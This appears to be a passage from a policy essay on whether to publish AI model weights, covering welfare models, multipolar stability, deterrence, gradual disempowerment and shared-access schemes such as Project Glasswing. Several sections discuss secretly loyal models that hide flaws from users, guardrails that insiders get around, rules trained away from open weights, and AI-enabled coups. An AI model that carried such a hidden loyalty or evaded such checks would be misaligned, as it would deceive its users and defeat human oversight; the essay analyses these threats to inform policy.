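The table above also leaves out people who would get a similar model some other way. Commey's mathematical analysis focuses on them. If a developer withholds its weights, a foreign intelligence agency might steal them, distill the model or use a competitor's. A small hospital trying to protect its computers may have none of these options, so withholding the weights could delay the hospital longer than the agency.

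Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having found a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Publication gives everyone access at once, so it adds the remaining e^(−λt). With Commey's baseline rates, the position after one year is:

| Group | Rate λ | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Added by publication |
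|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points |

Publication helps opportunists most, then defenders, then spies. Commey calculates welfare, in arbitrary units, as the benefits of access minus the harm from attacks and a one-off penalty for releasing something that nobody can recall. The baseline assumes that built-in safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13 per cent less effective, and that sophisticated adversaries remove them. Commey compares four policies, first at the baseline and then across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

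| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the assumptions to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Across a wider range of assumptions, controlled access was best in 32.3 per cent of combinations, about as often as immediate release with safeguards. It was best in only 2.5 per cent of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2 per cent when misuse was in the highest quarter.

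The model includes the danger of a power grab only as part of a one-off penalty for controlled access, which also covers security breaches and service failures. The baseline sets this penalty at zero. When Commey varied it, controlled access was best in 25.8 per cent of combinations with the penalty in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7 per cent with it in the highest quarter. Someone who takes the risk of a coup seriously should therefore find controlled access less attractive than the baseline suggests.

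### Does restriction move the danger elsewhere?

Gomes argues that restricting open weights can undermine safety by pushing people towards sources that are harder to supervise, such as unofficial copies or suppliers in countries with weaker rules. Gomes adds that those who stay within the law become more dependent on a few foreign cloud companies. As evidence that people evade controls, Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned.

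Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows that restrictions make the world more dangerous overall. An employee using a forbidden chatbot to write a report is little evidence of what a terrorist would do, and smugglers who evade a rule may still get fewer chips than they would without it. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks but argues that displacement may cancel the gain if people have no supervised alternative.

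Gomes proposes controlling the chips instead of the weights. New AI chips would contain a tamper-resistant processor that keeps a signed record of large training runs and checks in regularly with an oversight body. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its capabilities. Existing chips would keep running for years without these controls, and small models can already run on consumer hardware.

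For models at roughly the current frontier, Gomes would also tie each running copy to approved hardware to prevent unauthorised copying, so people could hold the weights but would need approval to run them. A government planning a coup would have a strong reason to seize the approval system. Gomes recognises this danger and wants several parties to authorise any shutdown, with public logs and independent audits. Buterin's weekly signatures rest on the same idea of a central switch that nobody could operate alone, although both writers distrust central control.

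### Which facts would settle the disagreement?

It would be most useful to know how many people would cause serious harm with an open model and couldn't get equivalent help elsewhere. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. If even a few dozen of them lacked only expert advice, publishing a model that could provide it would be very hard to defend, but the model might change little if they also lacked laboratories, materials and patience.

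The value of withholding a model also depends on how quickly determined adversaries can get a substitute. If spies could steal or copy the model within weeks, withholding it would mostly hold back defenders, but if it took them years, defenders with early access would have time to prepare. Commey notes that the lag between open and closed models doesn't measure this, because it is based on release dates rather than on when a particular group could use the models.

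Researchers could also measure how long defenders need to turn access to a model into protection. For software, they could record how long it takes to find a flaw, test the repair and install it everywhere, and how often a closed model refuses to help. For biology, the dispute between Amodei and Buterin is partly about whether detection, clean air and vaccines can arrive within weeks of a new virus or only after years. These times could differ so much between the two fields that it might be safe to publish a model good at finding software flaws but not one good at virology.

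The effect of publishing weights on the chance of a power grab is the hardest to measure, because nobody has yet attempted the kind of AI-enabled coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. Researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether an open model finds the flaws that a stronger attacker would exploit, but not whether a general would have refused to join a coup if the legislature had owned a better model.

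## Would a world with many holders of capable AI be stable?

In a multipolar world, several or many parties hold comparable power and none dominates. Such a world could last if defence were easier than attack and nobody's lead grew too quickly. It could also go badly without anyone seizing power, because competition might push people out of the economy and government. Open weights alone probably wouldn't create a multipolar world, because they would mostly give millions of people copies of the same few models. Those copies would share the same mistakes, which would make them a weaker check on a leader than models built independently.

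### Combining against the strongest

When one state grows much stronger than the others, the weaker states have a reason to combine against it, a response political scientists call balancing. Companies, or the provinces and agencies of a single country, could do the same.

Suppose a leader holds 40 per cent of all AI capability and ten other parties hold 6 per cent each. Six of them together have only 36 per cent, so at least seven must act together to outweigh the leader. The leader can prevent this by keeping four parties out of the coalition with threats, bribes or reassurance. Recruiting allies works even better, because the leader needs only two. The three of them would hold 52 per cent, and the remaining eight parties would hold 48.

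Each party would also prefer to let the others take the risk. If each joined independently with a probability of 70 per cent, the chance that at least seven would join would be about 65 per cent. If each party's probability of joining were 50 per cent, that chance would fall to 17 per cent. In practice the parties would watch one another, as soldiers do in Singh's account of coups, so the coalition might form all at once or not at all.

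The other holders also have to recognise the threat in time. If the leader hid its best model and appeared only four times as strong as each of them, five might think they were enough to counter it. The sum also assumes that capabilities add up, but seven weaker models might all miss a flaw that one stronger model finds.

Balancing becomes harder if capability compounds. In the table below, also illustrative, the leader's capability doubles every year while everyone else's grows by 50%.

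| | Leader | Each of the ten | All ten together | Parties needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 6 | 60 | 7 |
| After one year | 80 | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| After two years | 160 | 13.5 | 135 | 12, but only ten exist |

A lead in AI could grow so fast that a coalition waiting two years for clear evidence of it would act too late. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), warns that a state that automated its AI research might gain such a lead. A Lawfare analysis predicts that leads will be temporary, because weapons spread quickly even before the digital era and software is easier to copy. Publishing weights and methods helps followers catch up, but a leader can keep its latest work secret.

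### When attack is easier than defence

The ten parties may not need a coalition if each can defend itself alone. A rule of thumb in land warfare is that an attacker needs three times the defender's force at the point of attack. By that rule, the leader would need 18 of its 40 units to defeat one party, and could attack two at once. If it needed seven times the defender's force, it couldn't defeat even one. But if one unit of attack could overcome two of defence, the leader could defeat all ten at once with 30 units, and any four of them together could overwhelm the leader.

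In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states compete more fiercely for security when attack is easy and effective. Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997) calls the article one of the most influential in international relations in 25 years. Jervis was describing the security dilemma, in which the arms one state buys for protection make others less safe, so they arm too. When defence has the advantage, states can protect themselves while alarming their neighbours less.

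Jervis treated the advantage of striking first separately. Suppose a party loses 10 if its rival strikes first, 4 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither attacks. It does better to attack once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 40 per cent. If it lost 8 by striking first, the threshold would be 80 per cent. Two parties that both want peace could therefore fight because each fears the other, and a rumour of a secret AI breakthrough alone might start the fighting.

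Some scholars doubt that a greater advantage for attackers always makes things worse. Fearon suggested that it might make wars so unpredictable that cautious leaders avoid them. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defenders have a large advantage and worst when attackers have a moderate one. In the worst case, states have to pay for large arsenals to keep the peace, and still fight large wars if it fails. When attackers have a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be smaller and quicker. That is little comfort to people worried about a power grab, because they fear a quick and decisive victory.

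### What happens as both sides get better AI

AI could greatly increase the effort that both attackers and defenders put into a conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied whether this changes which side has the advantage. In their model of hacking, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and repairs D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number is:

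A × (N − D)/N

With 100 flaws and equal effort, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws. Eventually it helps the defender, who finds and repairs every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasion, where a large enough defending army leaves no gaps along the border.

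Missiles may be an exception. If each interceptor stops its target 70 per cent of the time, about three of ten missiles get through ten interceptors, and about 300 of 1,000 get through 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could launch enough interceptors to form a wall, because they would get in one another's way. Drones can hover and coordinate, so defensive swarms might be able to form one, but nobody knows yet. A world of robot armies could therefore be much less stable than one in which rivals mainly hack each other.

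The hacking result is less reassuring outside the model, because the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result also depends on defenders investing, which many organisations outside the leading technology companies may not do. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes a model in which a defender's investment in AI raises the return on the attacker's investment, so an early defensive advantage can erode.

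Biology looks worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even defenders with a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. In a field where attackers have the advantage, giving everyone equally capable AI would leave everyone exposed.

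### How things could go wrong without a tyrant

A world can keep its balance of power and still end in disaster. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI system causes it. In one of them, researchers publish an algorithm that can help manage companies. Competing firms automate their managers and then the rest of their staff to avoid falling behind. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another, too quickly for regulators to follow. They supply people with cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they have harmed anyone. Eventually they use up the farmland, water and oxygen people need, but people depend on them too heavily to shut them down.

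Critch then varies the scenario. In one version, firms automate engineers before managers. In another, banks and governments try harder to keep up, but countries with strict rules lose business to those with looser ones. Every version ends the same way because competition drives the process, so stopping or reforming one company would change little. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making individual AI systems safer.

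It isn't obvious why the owners of these companies would let them destroy the planet. If each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted, the shareholders could spend their profits on protecting the air and water. The stories are plausible only if the AI systems pursue goals their owners don't share, or if any owner who holds back loses out to the others.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people's participation. About 60 per cent of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI did the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. Companies that gained from replacing workers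 could also use their money to influence the laws that might have stopped them.

This is the same loss of dependence on other people that Davidson and colleagues fear, but it would happen without anyone plotting to seize power. People might stay comfortable while losing their influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

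*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts and notes that they assume AI keeps progressing while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because AI depends on chip factories, power grids and international trade. If the institutions that support these decayed, AI progress might slow too.

Open weights could speed up gradual disempowerment by letting every employer automate cheaply. A dominant developer could in principle slow down on its own, whereas hundreds of competitors would all have to agree to do so. But concentrating AI in a few hands is not much of a remedy, because a ruler who no longer needed workers or soldiers would have even less reason to listen to them.

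### Could rivals deter one another?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to keep the peace through "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start covertly and escalate to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. A state that expected this would have good reason not to try.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the comparison fails. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Rivals might not notice the progress, especially if the developer spread its training across many sites. Sabotage could also fail, or it could start a war. In 2018, the United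 States suggested that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that the threat of sabotage may not persuade a state to stop its programme. The state would lose about as much by stopping as by having the programme sabotaged.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. Rivals would act before a project succeeded, so they wouldn't need weapons that could survive a first strike. They propose fully automated AI research as a line that no state should cross, and expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to intervene. A state that crossed the line would also have to spend heavily to protect its project.

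This answers much of the comparison with nuclear weapons but leaves the problem of detection unsolved. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

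Other researchers would rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favours mutual restraint and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prepare to withstand rapid advances in other countries' military AI, whichever country is ahead.

Open weights are partly at odds with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, and a terrorist with a downloaded model has no data centre for a rival to threaten. But a defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, noted that states have less reason to sabotage one another when the gap between them is small, and counted stealing a rival's weights as a form of sabotage because it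 narrows the gap. If the leader published the weights of its best model, the gap would narrow without a theft.

Even successful deterrence would do little for people living under a dictator. The United States and China could deter each other for decades while a small group ruled each country.

### Trade and law

Parties also have less reason to fight when they gain from dealing with one another. Suppose two companies could each make 30 from an honest exchange, but either could make 100 by cheating. If they split the exchange into ten equal parts, cheating on the first part gains only 10 and puts the rest of the 30 at risk. Each company then makes more by staying honest until the last few parts. An open-ended relationship also avoids the problem of cheating near the end, because neither company knows which deal will be the last.

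This works badly against a power grab, because the winner may never need to deal with the losers again. Law can add a penalty, but only if the court can call on more force than the party it is judging. Against the leader with 40 per cent, the court would need the support of the same seven parties. So trade and law can help preserve a balance of power, but they can't easily replace one.

### Many powers or many copies?

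In a world with many holders of AI, several governments or companies might each train their own frontier models, or millions of people might have downloaded the same model.

| | Several frontier powers | Millions of copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can train a much better model | Each power | The developer |
| Effect if one developer stops publishing | The others continue | All the copies fall behind together |
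| Reach of a hidden flaw or loyalty | One power, unless they share models or training data | Every copy |
| Main danger | War, or a race that nobody can stop | A shared failure, or misuse by individuals |

Open weights mainly increase the number of people who can run capable models, not the number of frontier powers, because most people who download a model lack the chips to train its successor. Some governments and cloud companies could use published models and methods to start their own programmes, which would move the world towards several frontier powers. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Meta are already separate developers because they have their own researchers and computing power, which they would keep if they stopped publishing.

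Copies of a model add far fewer independent checks than separately built models. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model can find 50 of them. If ten copies all find the same 50, they miss the other 50. If ten separately built models each found a random 50, the chance that all of them missed a particular flaw would be 0.5¹⁰, about one in 1,000. Real models fall between these two cases, because different developers train on much of the same text and sometimes on the answers of one another's models, while copies of the same model may give different answers if people prompt or fine-tune them differently.

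Shared mistakes are also hard to notice. The Gradient Institute warns that when identical AI agents fail together, their agreement can look like confirmation. If a court, a newspaper and an army each asked a copy of the same model whether a weapon's software was safe, all three could receive the same wrong answer and trust it more because the others agreed.

This weakens the coalition of ten. If four of them relied on the same model and the leader knew how to disable it, the other six would have only 36 per cent. A secret loyalty to the leader in that model would have the same effect.

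Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders benefit when both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they would when using identical models. A defender who uses an open model thoroughly can repair most of the flaws an attacker with the same model would find. That protects against criminals who download the same model, but not against a leader whose private model can find flaws the open one misses.

People who hold copies of the same model can still be independent of one another. A judge, a journalist and an officer have different evidence and different powers, and one who discovers a fault in the model can warn the others. But they would be better able to catch the model's mistakes if they used several different models, even if some were weaker. If there were 100 flaws to find, two separately built models that each found a random 40 would together miss about 36, while any number of identical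 copies of a model that found 50 would miss 50.

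## Can power over AI be spread without publishing the weights?

A developer can give several independent institutions access to a powerful model without publishing its weights. This could remove much of the danger of exclusive access while keeping the model away from terrorists. But a company or government can usually withdraw that access, perhaps during a crisis, when others need it most.

### One holder, several or everyone

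Davidson and colleagues compare what happens when one actor, several trusted actors or everyone holds a dangerous capability. They consider a single holder the worst case for coups, because nobody else has comparable tools for resisting a power grab or detecting a hidden loyalty. If everyone has the capability, so do terrorists and hostile states. They therefore recommend sharing the most dangerous capabilities among several trusted parties who monitor one another, and making most other capabilities public. Locking a capability away from everyone is also risky, since an insider who got around the guardrails would become its only holder.

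A made-up example shows why a few holders might be enough. Suppose each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to join a power grab, which succeeds only if more than half of the holders join. Each also has a 0.01 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster.

| Independent holders | Chance that more than half would join a power grab | Chance of a disaster in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% |
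| 5 | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 9.5% |

Here the first few holders provide nearly all the protection against a power grab, while the risk of disaster keeps growing with each holder added. This assumes the holders are independent of one another, and real holders rarely are to that degree. If one president can threaten all ten holders, they provide little more protection than a single holder would.

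The right number of holders also depends on the capability:

| Capability | Who should have it, according to Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| Hacking | First those who secure critical systems, then a wider group |
| AI research | Employees on several teams and outside auditors, so that nobody can plant a loyalty the others can't detect |
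| Political strategy and general office work | The public if possible; otherwise the developer's board and staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Davidson and colleagues want trusted parties to get the same level of access as the head of state and the developer's executives, though whoever has the most chips could still get more from a shared model.

### Access for auditors and legislators

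Auditors inside a lab can search its training records for secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues want them to see the full history of changes to the training code. If a company refuses, they suggest that its own staff do the deeper audit while outsiders do a more limited one. This is a much weaker safeguard against the company's leaders, because they employ the staff.

METR's visit to Anthropic shows that a lab can let outsiders in, although METR wasn't looking for loyalties. A developer can choose lenient auditors, and a president can appoint loyalists. Having auditors report to several parties, including the legislative opposition, would make both harder.

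Legislators and other officials need to use the model themselves to make access less exclusive, and they may have to wait for it. America's civilian cyberdefence agency, CISA, got full access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only in June 2026, about two months after the first companies. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency still had no clear guidance from the White House. A legislature that depended on the president's permission could wait much longer.

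### Defenders first

Project Glasswing is an example of giving defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, so they could find and repair flaws in important software. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, many of them providers of services such as power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) noted that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had reportedly got access too. In October, Anthropic let vetted security teams apply for one of three levels of access, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

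The participants found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. The project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). A month earlier, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) counted 26,153 findings reported by Anthropic, of which only 202 had been fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that 217 had been fixed by November.

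Those counts must miss many repairs, because Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. The backlog is still serious. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some open-source maintainers asked the company to slow down. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, and attackers can use any flaw that is still unrepaired by then.

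Early access for defenders makes it harder to stage a coup by hacking, and their repairs last even if Anthropic later withdraws the model. But early access doesn't help detect secret loyalties, because participants can use the model but can't examine its weights. A secretly loyal model could report most flaws and leave out the few that its master wanted to exploit.

The project also shows how a government might take over such a scheme. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about misuse and thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported. The plan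 soon went ahead in a larger form. But a government that already had the model had tried to keep others from getting it, and a president planning a coup could give the same reasons.

### Tiered and delayed release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers make each model only as open as tests show is safe. Developers would still publish most models. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as medical researchers apply for data from the UK Biobank. Others could use it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights.

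Vetted researchers who had the weights could search for secret loyalties almost as well as the public could. How much this would reduce the leader's exclusive access depends on how long everyone else has to wait for the weights. If the leader's capability doubled every four months, a year's delay would leave the public with an eighth of the leader's capability. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models might never be safe to publish, in which case most of the world would never get their weights.

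There is no common standard yet for releasing weights, so each developer decides for itself. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. According to Transformer, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss's release, without presenting comparable tests. An official standard would make release decisions more consistent, but whoever set the threshold could use it to keep a rival's model closed or protect a favoured company's lead.

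Weights released only to vetted users can also leak. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later.

### Several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy weapons from several suppliers, each using a different developer's AI to design them, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's AI can't spread to the whole force.

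Dividing the contracts is not enough by itself. With three equal suppliers, one disloyal company would still control a third of the weapons, more than Davidson thinks a coup might need if the other weapons did nothing. Those weapons would need to recognise the attack and respond. Davidson and colleagues suggest having AI systems from different developers monitor one another and giving people a simple off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. Someone would have to guard the switch, because plotters could use it to disable the weapons that opposed them.

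In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but it dropped Anthropic in 2026 after the company refused its terms. Having several suppliers helps a buyer who fears hidden loyalties. It can also help a president who wants obedient weapons, since the president can replace any company that objects.

### Rules against helping with coups

Davidson and colleagues also want developers to write rules against coups into model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. A model would follow the law and refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty in an AI system or get around a lab's security. For autonomous weapons, they tentatively suggest banning fire on the country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. They would also divide command, so that orders to a large force would pass through many officers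 or need several people's approval.

These rules are the most direct answer to singular loyalty, which the other arrangements barely affect. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, already prohibits the model from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But it covers only the company's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it. An executive could also train a version without the rule.

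The rules are hard to write because plotters will claim that the law is on their side. If a model follows the intentions of the people who wrote its specification, they gain enormous power. If it always defers to a court or committee, its members could stage a coup themselves. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues don't choose among these options, but they recommend testing models on as many strange cases as possible.

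Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train away its rules against helping with a power grab, so a developer that wants its best model to refuse all such requests has a reason to keep the weights private.

### A research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants to create a strong new AI developer outside the big labs. His July 2026 essay calls for a research commons in which universities, companies and public institutions would share frontier-scale computing power, top models and staff. Governments and philanthropists would help pay for it. He argues that the internet flourished because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee kept its foundations open. Researchers now need a company's permission to work at the frontier of AI, he says.

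The internet is an imperfect comparison. A published protocol costs almost nothing to use, while Konwinski himself estimates the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He accepts that a commons won't match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that having less money will lead its researchers to methods the labs have overlooked.

Existing projects are much smaller. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models. Marin has 792 donated chips. Konwinski reports that researchers at a meeting called Open Frontier resolved to build the commons, but he gives no budget, timetable or site.

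A commons could weaken exclusive access if it stayed close to the frontier. It could help more against secret loyalties, by training auditors who don't work for the labs and by building models whose data and code outsiders can check. Its backers could still influence it. Marin depends on a gift linked to a chip company, and a government funding a commons could withdraw the money.

### Who can withdraw access?

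Supporters of open weights can object that all these arrangements have a gatekeeper. A developer can close an account, a minister can dismiss the auditors, and a president can cancel a planned release. The June 2026 suspension showed that a government can cut off access to a leading model in one evening. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reports that when officials relaxed the order, they first restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 "trusted" American organisations. In a coup, the plotters would decide which organisations were trusted with access.

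One reply is that law can restrain the gatekeeper. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) also reports a lawsuit over the order. But courts often take months, so legal limits would help more against slow democratic backsliding than against a coup that lasts a weekend.

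Davidson and colleagues argue that safeguards can work even if a determined leader could remove them, because many leaders might try to seize power only if they saw an easy opportunity. Removing safeguards also warns other people. For example, a president who suddenly cut off the legislature's access to AI would cause more alarm than one who had never had to share it.

Some benefits also last after access ends. Users keep the security repairs they have installed, and auditors still know what they found. Open weights depend on the developer as well, since it can decide not to publish its next model. But the objection still holds on one point, because none of this gives the opposition a working frontier model on the day of a coup.

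### Combining the safeguards

Several arrangements work better together:

| Combination | How one covers the other's gap | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors and several suppliers | If auditors miss a loyalty, it affects only part of the army | Every supplier obeys the same president |
| Defenders first and a fixed date for public release | Repairs make the release safer, and the date ends the defenders' exclusive access | Few repairs are finished in time, or a government cancels the release |
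| Rules against coups and usage records that several parties can read | The records may expose someone trying to get around the rules | An executive runs a copy that keeps no records |
| Access to the best closed model and a downloaded open one | If the access ends, people still have the open model | The open model is several months behind |

Vetted institutions in several countries could also hold the weights of a leading model and run it on their own chips. No single government could then take the model away from all of them. This would preserve the main advantage of open weights, that nobody can easily take them back, while limiting the holders to perhaps ten instead of millions.

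The main risk is that the weights leak. If ten institutions held them and each had a 2 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 18 per cent. That might be acceptable for a model that the developer already planned to publish a year later, because a leak would only bring the release forward. It would be far too high for a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus. Letting the institutions use such a model on closely guarded computers would be safer, even though somebody could then cut off their access.
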